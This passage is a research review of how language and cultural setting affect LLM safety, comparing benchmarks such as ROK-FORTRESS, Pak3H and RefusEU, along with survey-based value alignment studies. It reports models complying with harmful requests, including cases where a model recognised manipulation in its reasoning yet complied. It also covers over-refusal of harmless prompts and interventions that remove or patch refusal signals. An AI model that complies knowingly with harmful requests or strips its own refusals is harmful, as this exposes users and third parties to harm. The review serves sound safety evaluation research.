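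Each task has about six yes-or-no questions on whether the reply contains particular harmful details. Three models answer each question by majority vote, and each question has a weight from 1 to 3 according to severity. The risk score is the weight of the "yes" answers as a percentage of the total weight, or zero if the tested model refuses. For example, if three questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and only the first two get a "yes", the score is 50.

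With R as a model's average risk score, the two main measures are

language difference = R(English) − R(Korean)

setting difference = ½ × {[R(English, US) − R(English, Korea)] + [R(Korean, US) − R(Korean, Korea)]}

The language difference uses the 565 tasks without a country, and the setting difference uses the other 670. A positive value means that Korean, or a Korean setting, lowers the risk.

In an invented example, a model scores 40 in English with a US setting, 28 in Korean with a US setting, 32 in English with a Korean setting and 27 in Korean with a Korean setting. Changing the setting from US to Korean lowers the score by 8 points in English and 1 in Korean, so the average setting difference is 4.5 points. Switching from English to Korean lowers it by 12 points in the US setting but only 5 in the Korean one. The 7-point gap between these two drops is the interaction. A developer who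 measured each change separately and added the effects would predict a score of 40 − 12 − 8 = 20 for Korean with a Korean setting, and so underestimate the risk for Korean users by 7 points.

### Lower risk in Korean and in Korean settings

Averaged over the 14 models, the language difference was 10.2 points and the setting difference was 4.5. In English, all 14 models scored lower with a Korean setting than with a US one, and 11 did so in Korean. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, had the largest setting difference, at 12 points, so a model from Korea does not necessarily treat Korean and American details alike.

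The average setting difference combines many changes in both directions. Lee and colleagues examined 1,824 cases in which the setting affected whether a model complied. The model refused only the Korean version in 59% of cases and only the US version in 41%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a detailed answer about acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. The Incheon refusal suggests that part of the setting difference may reflect differences in law, which a model should take into account.

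In two models, a Korean setting clearly weakened the effect of the Korean language. The interaction was 7.7 points for K-EXAONE and 7.0 for Kanana 2, both Korean models. Llama 4 Maverick's interaction of 5.6 points was no longer significant after correction for testing 14 models. One possible explanation is that Korean text and Korean names both signal the same risk, so the second cue adds little. But the other two Korean models showed no such pattern, and Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

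### A language difference in refusals

The published refusal rates allow a calculation of the language effect for prompts with a Korean setting:

| Prompts refused | English | Korean | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models, harmful prompts | 63.7% | 68.2% | 4.5 |
| Closed models, harmless prompts | 10.9% | 14.7% | 3.8 |
| Open models, harmful prompts | 25.4% | 29.2% | 3.8 |
| Open models, harmless prompts | 6.7% | 7.9% | 1.2 |

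The signal detection measure d′, an estimate of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, is nearly the same in English and Korean, at 1.58 and 1.52 for closed models and 0.84 and 0.86 for open models. For closed models, the other measure, c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, falls from 0.44 in English to 0.29 in Korean. Judged by refusals alone, these models are more cautious in Korean but no better at recognising harm. The same figures can't isolate the effect of the setting, because the published rates for the US setting also include the tasks without a country.

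Open models' risk scores were 13.7 points lower on average in Korean. Extra refusals explain little of this drop, so the replies must have contained less harmful detail. Spoiled wording in the Korean prompts is a likely reason, since the language difference shrank to 0.9 points with plain requests and reversed for open models from outside Korea.

The setting difference may have the same weakness, since replacing American names could also disrupt a carefully worded prompt. Lee and colleagues give no average setting difference for plain requests, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5-point difference would remain for them. Some older evidence suggests that the setting matters little. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that models that often complied with requests about one country also did so for other countries.

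### Studies that found more risk in Korean versions

Translated tests now show little difference between languages for many large models. Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, and found average unsafe response rates of 24.5% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. Some models still had a wide gap, such as Llama-3.1-8B with 17.4 percentage points. A developer of a leading model could find almost no gap on this test and still miss local harms.

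Choi and colleagues built their test around such harms. For each of ten countries, they produced 450 prompts in a local language on 50 topics, half common to all countries and half specific to that country. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | United States | South Korea | United Arab Emirates | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 63.8% | 33.8% |
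| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 69.3% | 84.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 78.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 74.2% | 80.0% | 32.0% |

All four models did worse on the Korean prompts than on the American ones, the opposite of the main result in ROK-FORTRESS. The way the prompts were made may explain much of this difference. Choi and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request in the local language until the attack worked on other models, so the Korean attacks lost nothing in translation, whereas those in ROK-FORTRESS were first written in English.

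The results still don't isolate the effect of culture. Each country in this test has its own language, so a difference between Korea and the United States could come from language or culture. The attacks may also differ in strength, because the researchers developed them separately for each country.

*CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the cultural setting because it compares two sets of prompts in Korean. According to Lee and colleagues, prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean test that combines text with images, also found that local content made attacks more successful.

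The studies localised different things and scored the replies differently:

| Study | Local content | Origin of the prompts | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Korean names, same harmful aim | People wrote them in English, then translated and adapted them | Share of listed harmful details | Safer with Korean names |
| *CAGE* | Prompts adapted to Korean culture, in broad categories of harm | A language model generated them | Success or failure | Less safe than direct translations |
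| Choi and colleagues | Local details and local harms | A language model refined attacks in Korean | Success, including partial or indirect help | Less safe than the US prompts |

Both sets of results could be right, because a model might refuse a familiar request more often when it names a Korean agency, yet fail to recognise a specifically Korean crime.

The results also depend on which models are tested. In ROK-FORTRESS, Gemini 3 Pro was one of only two models no safer in Korean on the tasks without a country. In the table above, the gap between Korea and the United States ranges from about 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, with the other two models just over 30.

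Errors by the judges are a less likely explanation for the lower risk in Korean. In ROK-FORTRESS, the judge panel's scores correlated less closely with human scores for Korean translations (0.75) than for the original English prompts (0.86). But when people scored a sample, all five models they checked still had lower risk in Korean, though the difference was significant for only two.

### The Urdu results in Pak3H

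Pak3H seems to show that local content makes models much less safe. The share of unsafe responses rose from 74.12% in English to 88.74% in an Urdu version adapted to Pakistan. Hashmat and colleagues attribute the rise to local risks, such as sectarian conflict, that English-centred training does not cover.

Hashmat and colleagues translated 12,584 existing prompt-response pairs from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset, into Urdu, and a classifier rated both versions. No model answered the prompts in this part of the study. The figures measure how often the classifier labeled existing text unsafe, so they are not evidence of a refusal gap.

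Local content can't explain most of the rise either. The annotators adapted only about 16% of the pairs to Pakistan. If 74% of those pairs already counted as unsafe in English, at most 26% could change from safe to unsafe, which would add about 4 points to the total. The observed rise is 14.6 points. Machine translation without adaptation or correction produced an even higher unsafe share, 93.06%. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from the translation or from the classifier, which was trained mainly on English. In a check of 300 examples, the classifier agreed with human labels on 92% of the English texts and 88% of the Urdu ones. These error rates could account for much of the rise if most of the Urdu errors were harmless texts labeled unsafe.

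Pak3H has better evidence on helpfulness, where three models did answer the prompts. A judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it won. The table shows how many percentage points this rate fell from English to Urdu.

| Model | Fall for translated items | Fall for localised items | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
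| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.9 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

The extra fall suggests that Pakistani content is harder for these models than Urdu alone. But there are only 335 localised items, and by a rough calculation only Llama's extra fall is too large to be easily explained by chance. The original English versions of these items also had lower win rates, so the two groups of items differ in more than culture.

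### Large language effects without any local content

A model's safety can vary greatly between languages even when the content stays the same. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) translated 280 English prompts into five Indian languages for a test called CompositeHarm. Averaged over three open models, 4.7% of replies were harmful in English, 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati. The Hindi and Gujarati prompts had the same content, so cultural content can't explain the difference between those two results. The models' command of each language or the quality of the translations might explain it.

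Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful. This group made up 56% of replies in each of English and Gujarati, assuming no reply counted as both a refusal and harmful. In one case, a model answered a Kannada request for a phishing email by describing the state of Karnataka.

Shukla and colleagues also conclude that harms set in everyday contexts carry over to other languages less strongly than deliberately disguised attacks. They give few figures for this comparison, and models mostly gave off-topic replies to the contextual prompts. Since all the prompts came from English datasets, the test can't show how models handle harms missing from those datasets.

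### Harms that English data leaves out

Test sets for particular regions start from local needs instead. Before *IndoSafety* (2025), Cendol, an Indonesian model, had only 187 examples of safety data, and its developers tested it on translated English benchmarks. *IndoSafety* added 2,514 prompts for the Indonesian context. A further test set covers standard and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, including Javanese. Because the country stays the same while the language changes, matched prompts could show how much protection Javanese speakers lose even when the content is familiar to them.

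*UbuntuGuard* (2026) adapts the safety rules, as well as the requests, to local contexts. First, 155 experts in sensitive fields, including healthcare, wrote difficult queries relevant to African settings. The researchers turned these queries into written safety policies for particular contexts and tested 15 models against them, including eight guardian models, which screen messages for harmful content. Most guardian models use a fixed list of harm categories, so they can miss a local risk that fits no category, even if they understand the language.

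*SafeWorld* (2024) distinguishes cultural safety (respecting a society's norms) from legal safety (following a country's laws). Lee and colleagues report that it draws on human-verified norms and policies from 50 countries. Countries that share a language can differ in both norms and laws. Legal advice in Spanish could be right in Spain but wrong in Mexico, and a test that doesn't distinguish between Spanish-speaking countries would miss the error.

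Answers to harmless requests may also cause local harm. Choi and colleagues separately tested whether models would notice a culturally sensitive detail hidden in an ordinary task. For example, a model might recommend chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. Models that resisted attacks well were not always good at noticing such details, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee cultural knowledge.

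Replies about local harms can also be hard to judge. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that South Asian prompts about caste stereotypes or political disinformation led to widely different judgements, from "safe" to "refusal" or "ambiguous". They suggest that both the models' thresholds and the meaning of the requests may vary with cultural context.

### What a two-by-two test can identify

Testing every combination of language and cultural setting gives the average effect of each and shows whether their combined effect equals the sum of the two. ROK-FORTRESS does this for one pair of languages, one pair of countries and requests that make sense in both countries. It cannot fully separate these effects from damage done to the prompts by translation or adaptation, because every localised version derives from an English original. Writing half of the tasks in Korean first and then adapting them for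 the United States would show how much the direction of translation matters.

Testing harmless prompts in all four versions also helps separate two of the causes in the threshold model of refusal. If refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together while d′ stays the same, the scores have probably moved relative to the threshold. A fall in d′ could still mean either weaker recognition or a failure to act on it, but the model's reasoning, where visible, may help tell these apart. Lee and colleagues examined cases where a model complied with only one version of a request and its reasoning was visible. In about a third of these, the model recognised the manipulation in its reasoning but complied anyway.

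The design assumes that Americans and Koreans would agree on whether a request is harmful, and it cannot measure whether they do, because all four versions keep the same harmful aim and the scoring questions differ only in language and local names. Checking this assumption requires labels from people in both countries, just as estimating the effect correlation in genetics requires trait data from both populations.

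This method also cannot measure the effect of setting on harms that exist in only one country. Jeonse fraud, for example, depends on a Korean deposit system that has no American equivalent. A researcher could write a prompt about it in both Korean and English and measure the effect of language, but the setting difference is undefined because there is no US version of the prompt. The *ALDH2* variant presents a similar problem in genetics because it strongly affects drinking in East Asian populations but is almost absent from European data.

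## Values on which cultures disagree

The tests described so far are mostly based on the assumption that people everywhere want a model to refuse the same requests, which is reasonable for requests such as bomb-making instructions. But developers also train models to handle questions about abortion, homosexuality, religion and the roles of men and women, and opinion on these differs greatly between countries. Many people will think a model is wrong if it answers these questions the same way everywhere, and others will think so if it adapts its answers to each country.

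The genetic counterpart to this disagreement is a correlation below one between genetic effects in two populations, which a larger study of the original population cannot raise. Similarly, more text in a language does not by itself change a model's values. If a developer translates English safety examples into Arabic, the model learns to apply the same values in more fluent Arabic.

### Three kinds of mismatch

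A model sometimes expresses a shared value poorly in a particular language. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but Amharic speakers presumably don't want more help with crime than English speakers do. Better safety training in Amharic should bring the refusal rate closer to the rate in English.

A model can also misapply a shared value when it doesn't know the local facts. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) warns that models may mistake questions about religious practice in Muslim-majority countries for extremism. The developer and the user agree that a model should not help extremists, but the model misjudges what is ordinary. Local knowledge could correct that error.

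In other cases, people disagree about what is right. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, people rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A model may interpret this question correctly in Arabic and report the average answer in Jordan accurately, but neither ability determines how it should answer a Jordanian user who asks for its view.

Comparing several versions of a question can help separate weak language skills, missing knowledge and differences in values. If a model predicts Jordanian opinion well in English but badly in Arabic, the problem is probably its Arabic. If it predicts badly in both, it probably lacks knowledge about Jordan. If it predicts well in both but gives a different answer when asked for its own view, the difference is over values.

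### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Most researchers measure a model's values by giving it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of people in each country. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues released an early example, GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarises later findings that models' answers resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, and that naming another country or using its language moves the answers only part of the way towards those of people there.

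*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions, across seven languages and 13 countries. It asked each question in four ways. One version used the local language but named no country. In the others, the user mentioned being from a particular country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

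The researchers measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the spread of human answers. They then subtracted it from the distance for the model's plain English answer. For example, when GPT-5.4 predicted how someone from a country would answer, its distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, a gain of 0.073. A negative value in the table means the prompt moved the model further from local opinion.

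| Model | Local language only | User's country mentioned | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it tied for best. So most of these models contain more information about local opinion than their own answers reflect. Even the largest gains removed only about a fifth of the distance.

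The improvement was greatest on religion and smallest on subjects such as trust in institutions and democracy. It was also larger for Jordan, Egypt, India and China than for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models seem to have learned the broad contrasts between countries better than the finer ones.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three models built for particular languages. When predicting answers in Arabic, the Arabic model, Jais-2-8B, moved away from local opinion (−0.022), while the four general models improved by 0.036 to 0.121. The Russian and Hindi models improved slightly, but much less than GPT-5.4 did. The comparison is not quite fair because the local models are small, but it shows that training on a language does not guarantee that a model will represent its speakers' values well.

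### Values in the Middle East and North Africa

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed regional study. It compared 26 models' answers to 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries. The models answered with no identity given, as a person from one of those countries, or as an observer predicting the average person's answer. The questions were asked in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

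They measure agreement with the survey average:

agreement = 1 − |model's answer − average human answer| / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

If a model answers 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the country's average is 2.5, the agreement is 1 − 4.5 / 9 = 0.5.

Switching from English to the local language lowered agreement by 0.050 on average, about half a point on a ten-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic. The size of the drop depended on the language and on how the researchers asked.

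| Version of the question | Arabic | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a person from the country | −0.016 | −0.036 | −0.054 |
| Predict the average person's answer | −0.033 | −0.092 | −0.076 |

The headline figure of 0.050 is close to the plain average of these six values. Counting every country equally would give a loss of about 0.03, because 14 of the 16 countries are Arabic-speaking. Zahraei and colleagues also acknowledge that their study can't show whether the models know less about local values in these languages or just understand the languages less well.

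The models' answers also varied less between countries when the prompts were in Arabic. In Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The surveys show differences between these countries, for instance between the Maghreb and the Gulf. A developer who adapts a model to "Arabic values" could therefore misrepresent most Arabic-speaking countries.

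Refusals also depended on the version of the question. The researchers identified 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. When models answered as a person from the country, they refused 24% of these in English but only about 16% in the local language. Zahraei and colleagues report that refusals rose in the local language when models instead predicted the average person's answer. On the sensitive questions alone, however, their figures show a small fall, from 17.6% to 16.4%, so the rise must come from the other questions. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly in English leaves models poor at judging what is risky in these languages.

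### Whether safety training hides cultural knowledge

Zahraei and colleagues' main claim is that a model has often learned the local answer to a sensitive question, but safety training stops it from giving that answer. They tested this on questions the models refused to answer. Before writing its first token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, including the numbers that stand for the survey answers. The researchers kept only those numbers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate the average answer.

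Suppose the probabilities for answers 1 to 4 are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average answer is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7. If the country's average is 1.5, agreement is 1 − 0.2 / 3 = 0.93, even though the model refused to answer.

On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers had an average agreement of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. Agreement was also higher for the hidden answers in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through safety training or similar stages. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto".

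They also intervened directly in the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the strength of the refusal signal moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and weakening it produced the answer the model had been about to give. Tulu-3-8B answered some questions about one country but refused the same questions about another. When they copied the model's internal activity from the answered version of a question into the refused version, the model answered in 42 of 48 cases. Copying in the opposite direction produced a refusal in only 7 of 48.

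These experiments are good evidence that refusal is a separate step that can block an answer. They are weaker evidence that the blocked answer contains detailed cultural knowledge. The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the method may favour hidden answers because it averages over several options. For example, a model might know nothing about a country whose average is 1.5 on a four-point scale. If it gives each option the same probability, its hidden answer is 2.5, with an agreement of 0.67. If it picks one option at random, its expected agreement is only 0.58. The researchers found no advantage for hidden answers on the 788 moderately sensitive questions, which is evidence against this explanation, but the models may be less certain about the most sensitive ones.

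A further test measured whether the hidden answers fit the country in the prompt better than they fit other countries. For most models, they fit it about equally well or slightly better. The hidden answers may therefore reflect a general idea of conservative opinion more than knowledge of a particular country, such as Algeria. The average difference also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the hidden answers still matched the spread of human opinion somewhat better.

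Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of suppression, in which models often refused to answer but were fairly accurate when they did. On another nine, models answered readily, but their answers were far from local opinion. Questions about homosexuality mostly fell in the first group and questions about gender equality in the second. Asking models for the average person's answer reduced refusals and brought answers closer to the survey average, but it also made them less varied than real opinion.

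Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the question. A model that won't give its own opinion on homosexuality may be doing what its developer intended. A refusal to report what most Egyptians think about it is harder to defend, because that question has a factual answer.

### How stable the survey answers are

These comparisons mean little if a model's answers change with how a question is posed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five large models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also had models choose between job applications written in different cultural styles,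 and those choices were unstable too.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this instability with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of values. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

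If a model's answers vary by 0.2 between runs and 0.9 between rewordings, and the models differ from one another by 1.0, the ratio of noise to differences between models is 1.1. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than those differences. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on homosexuality differed from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

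Some models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT-7B, an Arabic model, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so leaving them out would make a model look closer to local opinion than it is, or further away, depending on what it would have answered.

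The 42% needs careful reading because the ratio compares models with one another, not with countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer was clearly far from Egyptian opinion. All ten models that could be placed on the map were in its more individualistic, "self-expressive" half. Nguyen and Ahmad's results are a good reason to distrust any single model's exact position, but not the general finding that models lean towards Western values.

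Similarly, random changes in wording can't easily explain why nearly all the models Zahraei and colleagues tested did worse in the local language, since such changes would help some models and hurt others. But a translation that systematically changes the tone or meaning of the questions could lower nearly all the scores, even if bilingual speakers have checked it.

Researchers still use surveys partly because the alternatives have less coverage. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) notes that conversations and realistic decisions may also reveal values, but that no dataset of them yet covers many countries with the same measures and includes details about each person.

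### Disagreement within a country

A model that always gives the same answer cannot fully match the opinion of a country whose people disagree. Suppose 62% of people answer yes to a question and 38% answer no. By Wedgwood and colleagues' measure, a model that answers yes is 0.38 away from the country's opinion, and one that answers no is 0.62 away. Part of the distance they report is therefore unavoidable for any model that gives a single answer.

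In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) measured how much a person's agreement with AI models varies by country. They compared the answers of ten models with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, and scored each person's agreement with each model from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, the largest difference between any two countries. The average scores of Protestants and Muslims differed by 0.05. People with more education and money also agreed with the models more.

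Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics, such as religion, age and income, raised this to 28% to 43%, leaving more than half unexplained. As with genetic distance, a clear difference between group averages predicts little about one person. The scores measure agreement with models rather than values themselves, but they suggest that a model tuned to the Bulgarian average would still misjudge many Bulgarians.

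Social scientists disagree about how much country matters to people's values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) argue that values differ far more among people in the same country than between countries, while Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argue that nations are strong cultural units. The answer also depends on which questions are asked. Country mattered much less for most models when Wightman and colleagues used only a standard questionnaire about personal values than when they used their full set of questions, which included political and social attitudes.

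### What a model should do

Some people favour one standard everywhere, so that protection does not depend on a user's country or language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets the same limits on severe harms for every deployment, on grounds of human safety and human rights. Critics reply that a universal standard would in practice impose the values of rich Western countries on everyone else, and the survey results partly support this objection.

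Lucas and colleagues take the objection seriously but argue that abandoning common standards would leave speakers of low-resource languages with even less protection. They would apply universal rules only to harms such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions. This convincingly defends common rules for severe harms, but it does not justify giving everyone the same answer about abortion.

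Others want models to follow local norms. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments consistently ask for systems adapted to their countries, not merely translated. Scholars who criticise AI as a continuation of colonial power also want affected communities to have more authority over it. The main danger is that "local norms" come to mean whatever the government or the majority wants. Lucas and colleagues cite a Freedom House finding that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech the authorities dislike.

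Supporters can answer that communities, rather than governments, should define local harms. Lucas and colleagues also propose measuring how often a model refuses requests that the community considers legitimate, which would reveal some censorship. But a community contains minorities who may need protection from its majority, and averaging survey responses cannot settle who should represent the community.

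OpenAI and Lucas and colleagues both keep some things fixed everywhere and let others vary locally, but they differ on what may vary. Lucas and colleagues would let communities decide what counts as harmful beyond the universal rules. OpenAI promises that in its own products, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

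Under this compromise, someone still has to decide what belongs in the core. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet writing the core rules also involves moral choices. OpenAI consults the public on these. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and changed some rules where they disagreed. This is better than not consulting the public, but 1,000 people is about the sample size of an opinion poll in a single country.

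Suppose a young gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality asks a model whether to tell his family. Supporters of all three positions could agree that the model should know the law and warn him of the danger, but they would disagree about whether it should treat his sexuality as acceptable. OpenAI's rule about facts cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

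## What training data narrows the gap

In the simulations described earlier, a larger European study did not narrow the relative gap in the accuracy of polygenic scores. Geneticists have narrowed it by changing which data they collect and how they combine them. Safety researchers have begun similar experiments with refusal.

### How geneticists narrowed their gap

The most direct method is to recruit people from the missing population. *Polygenic prediction of major depressive disorder and related traits* compares two scores for depression in UK Biobank participants of African ancestry. One score used data on about 107,000 mostly African American people from the DNA-testing company 23andMe and explained 1.8% of the variation in liability to depression. The other used data on over 800,000 Europeans and did about as well. The 23andMe sample included 5,045 people with depression and the European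 sample included 246,363, so by this comparison it took nearly 50 European cases to match one case from the 23andMe sample.

When the local sample is too small to use alone, researchers can combine it with a large one from a distant population. *Improving Polygenic Prediction in Ancestrally Diverse Populations* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called PRS-CSx. The method estimates each genetic variant's effect separately in every population, but uses one shared setting for how strongly to shrink that variant's effects towards zero. Strong evidence for a variant in Europeans therefore reduces how much the method shrinks a faint signal from the same variant in a small African sample.

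Hoggart, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *BridgePRS leverages shared genetic effects across ancestries*, combine the samples in a different way:

1. Estimate effects in the large European study. Spread each effect over all the correlated variants in a stretch of DNA instead of picking the best one, because the best stand-in may be a different variant in the target population.
2. Take these estimates as a starting point and update them with the small study from the target population.
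3. Build a second score from the target population's data alone, to catch variants that are rare in Europeans.
4. Combine the scores, using weights that best predict the trait in a further sample from the target population.

The second step weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared standard error. In an invented example, the European study estimates a variant's effect at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, which includes an allowance for real differences between the populations. The local study estimates it at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04. The weights are therefore 2,500 and 625, and the updated effect is (2,500 × 0.10 + 625 × 0.02) / 3,125 = 0.084. If the local study were four times as large, its standard error would be 0.02 and the updated effect would be 0.06.

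Hoggart and colleagues tested BridgePRS on nine traits in a New York biobank. In people of African ancestry, the median R² was 0.044 with BridgePRS and 0.027 with PRS-CSx. Both methods used the same European and African data, so the gain came from how BridgePRS combined the data. The two methods did not differ significantly in people of South Asian or East Asian ancestry.

A third approach is to favor variants that probably cause the trait over variants that are only correlated with a cause, since causal effects do not depend on linkage disequilibrium. *Assessing polygenic risk score models* describes PolyPred, which adds a predictor based on likely causal variants to an ordinary one, and PolyPred+, which also includes data from non-European populations. But finding causal variants takes a lot of data. In Hoggart and colleagues' simulations, PRS-CSx, which narrows each region down to a few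 variants, did best when a trait had few causal variants and the data included them. BridgePRS did better in people of African ancestry when the trait had many causal variants with weak effects.

These methods narrow the gap but don't close it. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* reports that training on mixed data improved prediction of this heart rhythm disorder in several ancestry groups, but accuracy was still highest in Europeans. Li, Cai and Duan (2021), in *Targeting Underrepresented Populations in Precision Medicine*, warn that if effects differ too much between populations, adding data from the distant population can make predictions worse than using the local data alone. Their method therefore uses the local data to estimate how the populations differ, and corrects for the difference before pooling.

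### A remedy for each cause

The threshold model of refusal suggests a different kind of data for each cause of the gap.

| Cause of the refusal gap | Data that should help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too low for the threshold | A few labelled harmful and harmless requests | A repair with 32 of each closed about two fifths of the gap in three small models |
| Weak separation of harmful from harmless | More text in the language, and safety examples of both kinds | Gains from safety examples; almost none measured for text alone |
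| Harm recognised but not refused | Harmful requests paired with refusals, possibly in other languages | Training on shared safety pathways also helped languages left out of it |
| Harms missing from the English data | Requests that local people write and label | No direct test |

The last row resembles the case of the *ALDH2* variant: translating more English prompts into Korean would not produce an example of jeonse fraud.

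### Training in English alone

Most assistants have already had unpublished safety training, so it is hard to tell which refusals come from English examples. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) avoided this problem by starting with two Llama models from which others had removed the refusal direction. These models gave unsafe answers to 59% and 68% of the test prompts.

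The researchers then taught the models to refuse again, using direct preference optimisation on RefusEU, a new dataset in 12 European languages. Each item has a harmful question, a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. The questions cover the same 14 categories of harm in every language. The table shows average unsafe response rates in six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six that the researchers class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

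| Training data | Examples | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, low-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

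Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough to make a model safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. After English-only training, the larger model gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of the English prompts but 13.5% of the Slovak and 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. After training in all 12 languages, the Slovak and Slovenian rates were 0.7% and 1.5%.

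Results from the smaller model do not support it. Averaged over all languages, its unsafe response rate was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training on the full mixture. Part of this improvement may be of little use to the people asking, because the English-trained model replied in the language of the question much less often. The share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

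The full mixture also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, but quantity alone probably does not explain the larger model's results. Training on six times as much data from well-covered languages cut its rate in the low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling the data again and including the low-resource languages cut it to 0.8%. Training the model on 34,668 English examples would settle the question, but nobody has done that.

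RefusEU contains only harmful questions, so these results do not measure how often the retrained models would refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU. It gave no unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, three languages that are not in RefusEU. The model may have learned to recognise harm in general, or it may refuse too readily.

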